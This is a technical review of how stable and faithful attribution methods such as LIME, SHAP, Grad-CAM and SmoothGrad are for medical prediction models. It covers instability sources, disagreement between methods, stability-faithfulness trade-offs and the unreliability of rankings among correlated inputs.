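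The gradient has a guarantee of its own: it always detects whether the output reacts to an input if the change in question is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the explanation and asking the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than a rate K per unit of input, and the tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the patient's, the chance of detecting an effect of at least size ε is

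1 − (1 − 2ε / Kδ)ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With a rate of 1, five runs of the model are enough to find a 1% effect of a 5% change in one input with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels of a watermark changed together, the same certainty takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking a whole radiograph this way is out of the question. Checking whether one laboratory value matters for one patient takes less than a second.

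## In what ways can an explanation be unstable?

Two explanations of the same diagnosis can differ because the patient's data changed slightly, the explanation method uses random numbers, someone retrained the model, or a different method produced the second explanation. Papers often call all of these "instability", but a tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | Where a difference can come from |
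|---|---|---|
| The patient's data, slightly | Model and method | The model, the method or both |
| Only the method's random numbers | Model, patient and method | The method alone |
| The model, by retraining or fine-tuning | Patient and method | A real change in what the model relies on, or the method's reaction to changes that don't matter |
| The method | Model and patient | Different definitions of importance, or an error in at least one method |

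### Small changes in the patient's data

The two standard measures of input stability both search the neighbourhood of a patient x for a similar case x′ with a very different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Φ is the attribution, and the double bars stand for the size of a difference. Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

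S(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Suppose a method attributes 2.0 points of risk to a lactate of 4.0, 1.8 points to a lactate of 4.01 and 1.0 point to a lactate of 4.1. If 4.01 and 4.1 are the only neighbours of 4.0, the Lipschitz estimate is 0.2/0.01 = 20, from the neighbour at 4.01, and max-sensitivity is 1.0, from the neighbour at 4.1. The Lipschitz estimate is high when the attribution changes sharply over a small change in input, while max-sensitivity is the largest change in attribution a user could see.

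Max-sensitivity is easier to estimate than the Lipschitz measure. The tester draws random neighbours and keeps the largest change, although this can miss the worst case and so understate the instability. The Lipschitz estimate needs a guided search, for which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per case, or only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. When the inputs are yes-or-no facts, they compare each case with similar real cases instead. Neither measure has a natural threshold, and a method that gave every patient the same explanation would score zero, the best possible result. Both measures also grow tenfold if a method multiplies all its attributions by ten, so methods have to be put on a common scale before they are compared.

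Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for neighbouring points when the model was a linear classifier, but considerably different explanations when it was a small neural network trained on the same data. They also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a large network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map looked completely different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient methods.

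The linear classifier is a useful control because its inputs have the same weights everywhere, so if an explanation jumped there, the method would be at fault. With a neural network, some of the instability comes from the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this connection for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. Their Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise that the method adds to the input. Doubling the model's steepness therefore doubles the limit on how fast explanations can change. A developer looking for faults would want to see this instability, because a risk score that changes sharply with tiny differences in lactate is itself a problem.

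### Changes that occur in clinics

A stability test is informative about clinical use only if the change it tests could happen in a clinic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor differences, uneven lighting, patient movement and image compression. In radiography, differences in dose and small rotations matter. In pathology, laboratories stain tissue differently, and *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) notes that this could shift heatmaps even when the tissue is the same. It is still unclear how much it does.

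The change should also leave both the predicted label and its probability the same. If compressing an image lowers the probability of melanoma from 0.9 to 0.4, the model has reacted to the compression, and a faithful explanation should look different. Checking the label alone is not enough, because the probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing it. Faithful explanations can differ even when the probability is constant. For example, if either raised lactate or a raised heart rate can set off an alarm, two patients can get the same output for different reasons.

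Repetto and colleagues credit *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) with first showing that a minor change to an image can greatly alter the explanation of a model's prediction. The paper used adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to distort the explanation as much as possible. Such noise does not arise by chance, so the results show the worst case rather than what a radiologist should expect in routine use. However, someone could use it deliberately to make a model's explanations misleading without changing its predictions.

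Repetto and colleagues tested adversarial noise and ordinary corruption, using eight networks and ten explanation methods on images of skin lesions, retinas and children's chests. For the adversarial test, they changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range and kept the predicted label fixed. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet50, on skin lesions, where its accuracy on clean images was 0.91. The last two columns show the structural similarity between the heatmaps before and after the corruption, where 1 means identical.

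| Corruption | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial noise | Labels held fixed | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Compression and speckle noise reduced the network's accuracy so much that its heatmaps would be expected to change too. Lower contrast is the only ordinary corruption that comes close to testing the explanation's stability separately from changes in the model's predictions. When contrast was lowered, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) was very stable on this network but not on another, ConvNeXt, where the similarity of its maps was only 0.58 even though accuracy stayed at 0.93.

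Repetto and colleagues rate SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, and the similarity between its explanations of clean and corrupted images hardly varies from one corruption to another. But SmoothGrad normally draws new random noise each time it runs, so this similarity of about 0.6 may mostly reflect the difference between two runs. Running SmoothGrad twice on the clean image would test this. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On DenseNet121 with lower contrast, Grad-CAM++ scored better on structural similarity (0.95 against 0.60), but SmoothGrad scored better on pixel-by-pixel distance (8.6 against 11.9, where lower is better).

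### Running the same method twice

LIME's result depends on which random subsets of the input it switches off. With three inputs there are only eight subsets, and LIME could try them all. An image cut into 50 patches has about 10¹⁵, of which LIME tries a few thousand. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME on the same photograph and the same network that highlight different areas. The difference comes from the random sampling and gives no information about the photograph or the network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM involve no sampling and give the same map every time.

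This kind of instability is the easiest to measure, since the tester only has to repeat the run. More samples reduce it, but the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as long. In da Silva's pathology study, a version of LIME that averages three ways of dividing the image took 31.7 seconds per patch of tissue, compared with 0.06 seconds for Grad-CAM++. Four times as many samples would take about two minutes per patch, and a slide has 10,000 to 50,000 patches. Developers can also fix the random seed so that every run gives the same map, but this only hides the instability, because another seed would have given a different map.

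Gan and colleagues argue that an explanation should come with a margin of error. They compute the explanation many times and count how often each input's score exceeds a threshold. If the true median were no higher than the threshold, each run would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, so all ten out of ten runs would exceed it less than once in a thousand times. The resulting map marks each region as important, unimportant or undecided. Because they also add noise to the image before each run, their procedure measures input instability and the method's own randomness together. A tester could measure the randomness alone by leaving the image unchanged.

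The same randomness can distort measures of input stability. If LIME gives different explanations for identical inputs, its explanations for two nearly identical patients will also differ, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the patients produces a very large Lipschitz estimate. This may partly explain why LIME did poorly in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

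Hospitals and manufacturers update their models, and an update can change the explanations even when the diagnoses stay the same. Elangovan and Ting studied this in three networks that sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. All three had already learned from everyday photographs. Training on X-rays then adjusted only the final layer for the first ten rounds and the whole network for the next ten. Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps from rounds 8 and 19 for the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds.

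They used two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each map one weight, calculated from higher-order derivatives. For each image, they marked the cells above 20% of the maximum and calculated the overlap by dividing the area marked in both rounds by the area marked in either. An overlap of 1 means that the marked region was the same in both rounds.

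| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Both methods were applied to the same networks before and after the same training, so the networks alone cannot explain why the most stable one changes. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method, and that a claim about a model's "stable explanations" means little unless it names the method.

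The conclusion is sound, but the reversal is less solid than the table suggests. The averages give rare diseases extra weight, so tuberculosis, with 4.2% of the test images, determines more than half of each figure. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference classed as negligible in the paper's appendix. When each disease is taken separately, the order of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 reverses only for pneumonia. InceptionV3 is ahead on tuberculosis and lung opacity with both methods, and DenseNet201 is ahead on COVID-19 and normal images with both. The best evidence for the paper's thesis is the size of some changes between methods. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

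The ranking of models can also change with the measure of stability. ResNet50V2 ranks last on the overlap between marked areas, but first with both methods when Elangovan and Ting correlate the full heatmaps. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the lowest correlation, at 0.22. One would expect high overlap and low correlation from heatmaps that cover most of the image, because large areas overlap whatever the pattern inside them.

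A low score isn't necessarily a defect here. Between the two rounds, InceptionV3's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.767 to 0.965. With that much improvement, the network has probably learned to use different evidence, even for images it already classified correctly, and a faithful heatmap should show this. The experiment also compares two stages of one training process, so it doesn't isolate how much explanations depend on chance. To measure that, a developer would train the same network several times with different random seeds. The resulting networks can be equally accurate while relying on different inputs, especially when the inputs are strongly correlated.

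### How often methods disagree

Cross-method disagreement occurs when two explanation methods conflict on the same model's prediction for the same patient. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often met conflicting explanations. Elangovan and Ting describe the 84% as coming from a large study, but it comes from these 25 people, none of whom was interviewed as a clinician.

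The interviews are more useful for what they show about the meaning of "disagreement". Nearly all the participants thought it pointless to compare raw attribution values, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are on different scales. They worried when two methods named different top inputs, put them in a different order, or disagreed about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. For the top inputs, Krishna and colleagues define

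feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

With 12 inputs and lists of five, two random rankings would have an average agreement of 5/12, or 0.42, so a score of 0.6 is only about 0.18 above chance.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

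*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) ranked the 12 inputs of a diabetes model by SHAP, by LIME and by permutation importance, which shuffles one input across all patients and measures how much accuracy falls. The rank correlations were −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between LIME and permutation importance. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.11, which contradicts these results. With only 12 inputs, a correlation must exceed 0.576 in size to be statistically significant, so none of these values can be distinguished from zero, but moderate agreement between the methods can't be ruled out either.

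High blood pressure stands out, however, because it ranked 1st by SHAP, 8th by LIME and 12th by permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute its high SHAP rank to patients who also have high cholesterol, for whom SHAP credits blood pressure with part of the two conditions' combined effect. When they shuffled the blood pressure values, the model could recover much of the lost information from cholesterol and a second blood-pressure variable, so accuracy barely fell. A doctor who saw only the permutation ranking might conclude that the model ignores blood pressure.

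In pathology, the methods agreed more closely. Da Silva applied five variants of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two highlighted areas, ranged from 0.52 for Grad-CAM and a grid-based LIME to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and the averaged LIME. Da Silva takes the higher values as a sign that the highlighted regions influenced the networks. But two random masks that each cover half a patch have an expected Dice coefficient of about 0.5, so the figures are hard to interpret without comparing them to random masks of the same area.

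### Do methods that answer different questions need to agree?

Many researchers reply that disagreement between methods is harmless because each method measures something different. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the meaning of "removing" an input, and which altered inputs count as similar to the patient. They think asking which of two methods is correct is usually a mistake.

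Two different attributions for the same patient can both be mathematically correct if their baselines differ, as the hospital score showed. They can even have opposite signs. If risk rises steadily with lactate, a lactate of 2 raises the risk compared with a baseline of 1 and lowers it compared with a baseline of 3. The conflict over blood pressure also looks less alarming because SHAP explains individual predictions, while permutation importance measures a feature's effect on overall accuracy.

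But the reply works only if someone can say which question each method answers. This is possible for SHAP and permutation importance, but much harder for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which differ in how they weight gradients inside the network. No clinician has a question that one of these formulas answers and the other does not. A doctor who sees two different heatmaps therefore cannot resolve the conflict by learning the formulas, and most of the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had no principled way to resolve such conflicts either.

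Some disagreements between explanations are also errors. Two programs that estimate Shapley values for the same model, patient and baseline, with the same rule for removing inputs, should get the same numbers apart from sampling error. If they don't, at least one is wrong. Guided backpropagation mainly traces edges in the image, so its disagreement with other methods can't be explained by saying it measures a different property of the model.

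Elangovan and Ting accept part of the reply and use it to support their own position. If methods measure different things, a good stability score for one method is not evidence about the model's explanations in general. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a conflict between methods as harmless and also present one method's stability as evidence about all of them.

Running the model again can help settle a conflict between methods. If SHAP ranks blood pressure first for a patient and LIME ranks it eighth, a developer can change the blood pressure in the record, alone and together with cholesterol, and see how much the predicted risk changes. Developers need to check agreement too, because related methods can share mistakes. Gan and colleagues cite a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge on the same explanation, so using one to confirm the other adds little evidence.

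## Does making an explanation more stable make it less faithful?

A method that gives every patient the same explanation is perfectly stable, so high stability is worth little unless the explanation is also faithful. For a fixed model, stability and faithfulness can conflict.

Consider a risk score that ignores lactate up to a value of 2 and adds two points for every unit above it:

f(L) = 2 × max(0, L − 2)

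For a patient with a lactate of 1.9, a slightly higher or lower value doesn't change the model's output, so the slope is 0. For a patient with a lactate of 2.1, the slope is 2. An explanation based on slopes therefore has to change abruptly between two nearly identical patients. A more stable explanation would hide the threshold, which is the most important fact about this model.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a similar result for models whose output jumps. The proof requires explanations to be locally faithful, meaning that they must respond to what the model does near the patient. This rules out constant explanations, but no explanation that meets the requirement can be stable at a jump. The paper suggests either smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from the jumps. The second option is a fairer test, but it leaves out the patients close to a jump,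 whose predictions a doctor has most reason to question.

### The price of stability

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the conflict as an optimisation problem. Let wₙ be the explanation for patient n, ∇f(xₙ) the model's gradient for that patient, and sₙₘ the similarity between patients n and m. Then

faithfulness loss = Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²

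stability loss = Σₙₘ sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖²

The best explanations are those that minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. With a weight of 1 on faithfulness and λ on stability, the explanations a and b for the two lactate patients minimise

a² + (b − 2)² + λ(a − b)²

if their similarity is 1 and the pair counts once. The solution is a = 1 − 1/(1 + 2λ) and b = 1 + 1/(1 + 2λ).

| Stability weight λ | Explanation at lactate 1.9 | Explanation at lactate 2.1 | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss |
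|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first gains in stability reduce faithfulness less than later ones. Halving the difference between the two explanations loses only a quarter as much faithfulness as removing it completely. With a very large weight on stability, both patients get a slope of 1, which is wrong for each of them.

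Tadesse and colleagues add two properties. Smoothness means that similar inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar attributions. Complexity is the sum of the attributions' absolute values, and lower is better. They state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. But linearity removes only the conflict between faithfulness and stability. In the hospital score 2L + H + 0A, every patient has the same slopes (2, 1, 0), so using those slopes as the attributions is best for both. Complexity, however, is lowest when all the attributions are zero, and if lactate and heart rate count as similar inputs, smoothness is greatest when their attributions are equal.

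Widening the noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input can make explanations less faithful without making them more stable, although many users treat the noise width as a way to trade one for the other. Tadesse and colleagues tested this on simple functions with three inputs, and found this result for a sum of cubes. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so the differences between patients don't change. For an exponential function, the same averaging multiplies every slope by exp(δ²/2), which makes the explanations both less faithful and less stable.

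Their own method minimises the weighted sum directly, and it found the full range of best compromises on these functions. It has to consider many patients together, because each explanation depends on those of similar patients. It also becomes slow for some combinations of properties, and the user still has to choose λ.

### Faithful to which changes?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the stability of explanations depends on the robustness of the model. If the model is robust, its explanations can be stable without losing faithfulness. If it isn't, averaging the model over nearby inputs makes explanations strictly more stable but possibly less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four kinds of network. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency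 Maps* (2024) likewise finds that stronger smoothing moves SmoothGrad's maps further from the plain gradient.

Yeh and colleagues found that making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Max-sensitivity measures instability and infidelity measures unfaithfulness, so lower is better for both. On images of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On everyday photographs, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24.

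These results are compatible because the papers define faithfulness differently. Tadesse and colleagues point out that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to matching the gradient when the test changes are Gaussian noise and the distance is Euclidean. Smoothing can only reduce faithfulness when the plain gradient is the standard, because any change to the gradient counts as an error. Infidelity instead measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of changes that the tester chooses, and these can be large.

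For the patient with a lactate of 2.1, the table gives the infidelity of the true slope of 2 and the fully smoothed slope of 1 when the tester is equally likely to raise or lower lactate.

| Change in lactate | Infidelity of slope 2 | Infidelity of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 up or down | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 up or down | 1.62 | 0.82 |

The true slope predicts the effect of small changes exactly. But if lactate falls by a whole unit, the score drops by only 0.2, because it cannot go below zero, whereas a slope of 2 predicts a drop of 2. The best single slope for changes of one unit is 1.1 for this patient and 0.9 for the patient with a lactate of 1.9. These slopes predict the model's behavior over that range better than the true slopes do, and they are ten times closer together. Someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a substantial change in lactate therefore loses no faithfulness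 by choosing the more stable explanation.

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing an explanation reduces its infidelity under certain conditions. Roughly, the explanation must vary much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, and its errors must point in different directions so that averaging cancels them. They also show that an explanation far more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby, so instability beyond the model's own is evidence of unfaithfulness. However, they claim the benefit only for modest smoothing and warn that lowering sensitivity too far could push the explanation towards a constant one.

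Lower infidelity did not always help people understand the model. In another experiment by Yeh and colleagues, one classifier relied on a picture of a bird or frog and another relied on the caption beside it. Sixteen people had to work out from the explanations whether a classifier was using the picture or the caption. SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of plain gradients from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers only rose from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With an explanation optimised for this test, which had an infidelity of zero, 88% of answers were correct.

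Gan and colleagues also turn their repeated noisy runs into a smoothed explanation. For each feature, they average only the scores inside a confidence interval for the median, so a few extreme values have little influence. On images, this made explanations more stable than SmoothGrad did. Faithfulness changed only slightly on the original image and improved significantly under noise. For a method that explains text models, every measure improved, including faithfulness without noise. The scores under noise are less impressive than they look, because they measure the property that averaging over noise is meant to produce. The small effect on the original image is better evidence that explanations can be made more stable with little loss of faithfulness.

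When the instability comes from a method's own random sampling, reducing it with more samples costs computing time but no faithfulness.

### Smoothing the model instead

Developers who can change the model can also replace the lactate score with its average over all values up to one unit on either side. The averaged score's slope rises gradually from 0 at a lactate of 1 to 2 at a lactate of 3, and is 0.9 at 1.9 and 1.1 at 2.1. SmoothGrad would give the same two slopes for the original score if its noise were spread evenly over the same range. Both are wrong by 0.9 as gradients of the original score, but they are the exact gradients of the averaged score.

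A hospital that used the averaged score would therefore get explanations that are stable and also faithful by the strictest definition, but its predictions would change. At a lactate of 2, the original score is 0 and the averaged score is 0.5, and only clinical data can show which is better. If the hospital kept the original score but displayed the smoothed explanation, doctors would be reading an explanation of a model that the hospital doesn't use.

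Training can also make a network smoother. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) connects stable attributions to the smoothness of the model's decision surface. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. However, *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that adversarial training made attributions more stable on smaller data sets but not on larger ones, so the benefit may not carry over to large models.

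A clinician who looks only at the few most important inputs may not need every attribution to be stable. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) show an image for which two measures of stability rank two altered explanations in opposite order. The explanation closer to the original in overall distance shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%. They therefore train networks with two additional goals, to widen the gap in importance between the top inputs and the rest, and to limit how fast the gradient changes. This made the top inputs more stable under deliberate attack, and the networks kept their accuracy. A wide gap lets the attributions move a little without changing their order, so this kind of stability constrains the model less than keeping every attribution constant.

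### Eleven methods on photographs and medical images

If stability generally came at the expense of faithfulness, the most stable explanation methods would tend to be the least faithful. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on everyday photographs from ImageNet and on ten sets of medical images, including CT slices, retinal scans and tissue samples. They tested the methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, which learned by matching images to text. They conclude that faithfulness and robustness are "decoupled", but also describe "genuine trade-offs" between them. These are different claims, since a trade-off implies that one score tends to get worse as the other improves.

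The published ImageNet scores support the view that stability and faithfulness can vary independently. Across the 11 methods, the rank correlation between infidelity and sensitivity works out at −0.51 on ResNet-50, 0.35 on ViT-Base and 0.66 on CLIP. A trade-off would make all three values negative. On CLIP, the more stable methods were generally also more faithful.

Yeh and colleagues expected infidelity and sensitivity to fall together, and their main claim is about smoothing a given method. Kowsar and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this work, but the relevant comparison is between the same method with and without smoothing. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* contains two such pairs. Each cell gives infidelity, then sensitivity, for ImageNet.

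| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.087 / 0.477 | 0.075 / 0.773 | 0.083 / 0.350 | 0.086 / 0.196 |
| ViT-Base | 0.096 / 0.336 | 0.095 / 0.897 | 0.093 / 0.256 | 0.095 / 0.152 |
| CLIP | 0.139 / 0.351 | 0.150 / 0.814 | 0.131 / 0.339 | 0.138 / 0.204 |

On all three networks, smoothing integrated gradients produced the expected trade-off, making the explanations considerably more stable but very slightly less faithful. Smoothing plain gradients made them much less stable, although it is meant to stabilize them. The benchmark averaged only 25 noisy copies, which may be part of the reason. *SAM* (2020) had already found that SmoothGrad's maps depend on the number of copies, and that this effect was over five times larger for an ordinary ResNet than for an adversarially trained one. But random noise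 can't be the whole explanation, because smoothed integrated gradients also use it and became more stable.

Results also varied across the medical image sets. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on both scores for retinal OCT scans and for one of the three sets of organ CT images. It did worse on both for skin lesions and for one set of tissue images. On the other six sets, it did better on one score and worse on the other, or tied on one. A developer can't assume that smoothing that works on one kind of medical image will work on another.

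Infidelity may also not have measured faithfulness well here. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all 11 methods had infidelity scores between 0.075 and 0.090, while sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.773. Kowsar and colleagues included one method, which integrates gradients along random directions, as a lower bound on quality. Its infidelity was 0.083, the same as that of ordinary integrated gradients, but its insertion score was clearly the worst, at 0.149 compared with 0.630 for Grad-CAM. A measure that doesn't distinguish a deliberately poor method from a standard one will appear unrelated to almost any other measure.

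Kowsar and colleagues also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which removes information needed to measure infidelity. The correct attribution for the hospital score, (2, 1, 0), would become (1, 0.5, 0). If a tester then removed one input at random, the attribution's infidelity would be 0.42 instead of 0.

Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly 0 on ResNet-50, which means that its maps did not change at all. A constant explanation would also score 0. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the result to occlusion's fixed sliding window, but plain gradients are also deterministic and scored 0.477. Occlusion also had the worst infidelity of the 11 methods on that network. On one set of CT images its sensitivity was 0.898, so its apparent stability did not extend to all images.

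### Faithfulness and simplicity

Shortening an explanation can also make it less faithful, because it can leave out inputs that the model uses. How much is lost depends on how the contributions are spread across the inputs. Dropping age from the explanation (2, 1, 0) loses nothing, because age contributes 0. But if a risk of 3 points came from one contribution of 1 and twenty of 0.1, an explanation that showed only the largest would account for a third of the risk. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity by the mental effort it demands, although the formulas in use mostly measure its size.

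The way a method shortens an explanation also affects its faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute attributions because this is easier to optimise than the number of inputs in the explanation. With a penalty weight of 2 and a faithfulness weight of 1, the best explanation of the hospital score changes from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0). This removes heart rate, as intended, but also halves the contribution of lactate. Showing only lactate with its original value, (2, 0, 0), would be just as short and more faithful.

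For images, a simple explanation is usually a heatmap with a few broad regions instead of scattered dots. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace the dots to the networks themselves in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. Grad-CAM and similar methods produce cleaner maps by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network, and Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting loss of faithfulness the "explanation gap". The researchers also reduce the network's reliance on fine detail, so the explanation method has less to smooth away. A grainy map of a chest radiograph may therefore accurately show that the network depends on isolated pixels, and a developer who sees only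 the smoothed version could miss this fault.

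## Why do correlated measurements make importance rankings unreliable?

Creatinine and cystatin C both build up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, so a patient with a high level of one usually has a high level of the other. Suppose three risk models use these markers, with each level expressed in standard deviations above the average. A patient who is one standard deviation above average on both gets these results:

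| Model | Risk score | Attribution to (creatinine, cystatin C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × creatinine | (2, 0) |
| B | 2 × cystatin C | (0, 2) |
| C | creatinine + cystatin C | (1, 1) |

All three models give this patient a score of 2, and their scores for most other patients also nearly match. Each attribution is faithful to its own model, yet creatinine is the only input that matters in model A and has no effect in model B. A developer has no reason to prefer one model to another on accuracy, so which one a hospital gets may depend on the random seed used in training.

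A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as all models whose loss (a measure of prediction error) is within a relative tolerance ε of the best loss found. The paper treats conflicting explanations within such a set as a reason to ask whether they are faithful. Conflict alone does not show that any of them is unfaithful, since the three kidney attributions conflict and are all correct.

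### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of input j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value over many patients. A ranking is

- faithful to model f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f);
- stable if it is the same for every model;
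- complete if it always puts one of two inputs above the other, with no ties.

The "completeness" of SHAP values is a different property. The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, one model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more.

Suppose a ranking of the kidney markers had all three properties. Since it is complete, it puts one marker first, say creatinine. Since it is stable, it also applies to model B. But cystatin C is more important in model B, so a ranking faithful to B must put cystatin C first, which contradicts the ranking we started with. If the ranking puts cystatin C first instead, the same contradiction arises with model A.

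The proof is short because its assumption, the Rashomon property, already contains the conflict. It is harder to establish when trained models have this property. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when two inputs are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs inside any model then gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite order of importance. A training method that treats all inputs alike is equally likely to produce either model.

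They also state that any correlation above zero is enough to make rankings unreliable, which is too strong. In their own test on loan data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the two kept a stable order because age contributed about three times as much. Rankings become unreliable when inputs are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

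Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property and nothing about how models are trained. To apply it to gradient boosting, they add four axioms about how often the trees use each input. Their formula for how unequal the importances become uses nine axioms, and some of their results on averaging use all sixteen. They argue for the random forest bound informally, outside Lean.

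The Lean proof guarantees that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that real training software satisfies the axioms. For gradient boosting, the axioms imply that the favoured input in a correlated group is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the others, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. When Caraker and colleagues counted how often trained models used each input, the factor was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A corrected formula fits well for trees with a single split. The impossibility result therefore holds whenever two models rank a pair in opposite orders, but the predicted size of the imbalance is only a rough guide.

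### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 boosted models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two inputs in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. In a separate group of nine "healthcare-related" data sets, six were unstable, although one of the nine concerns software defects.

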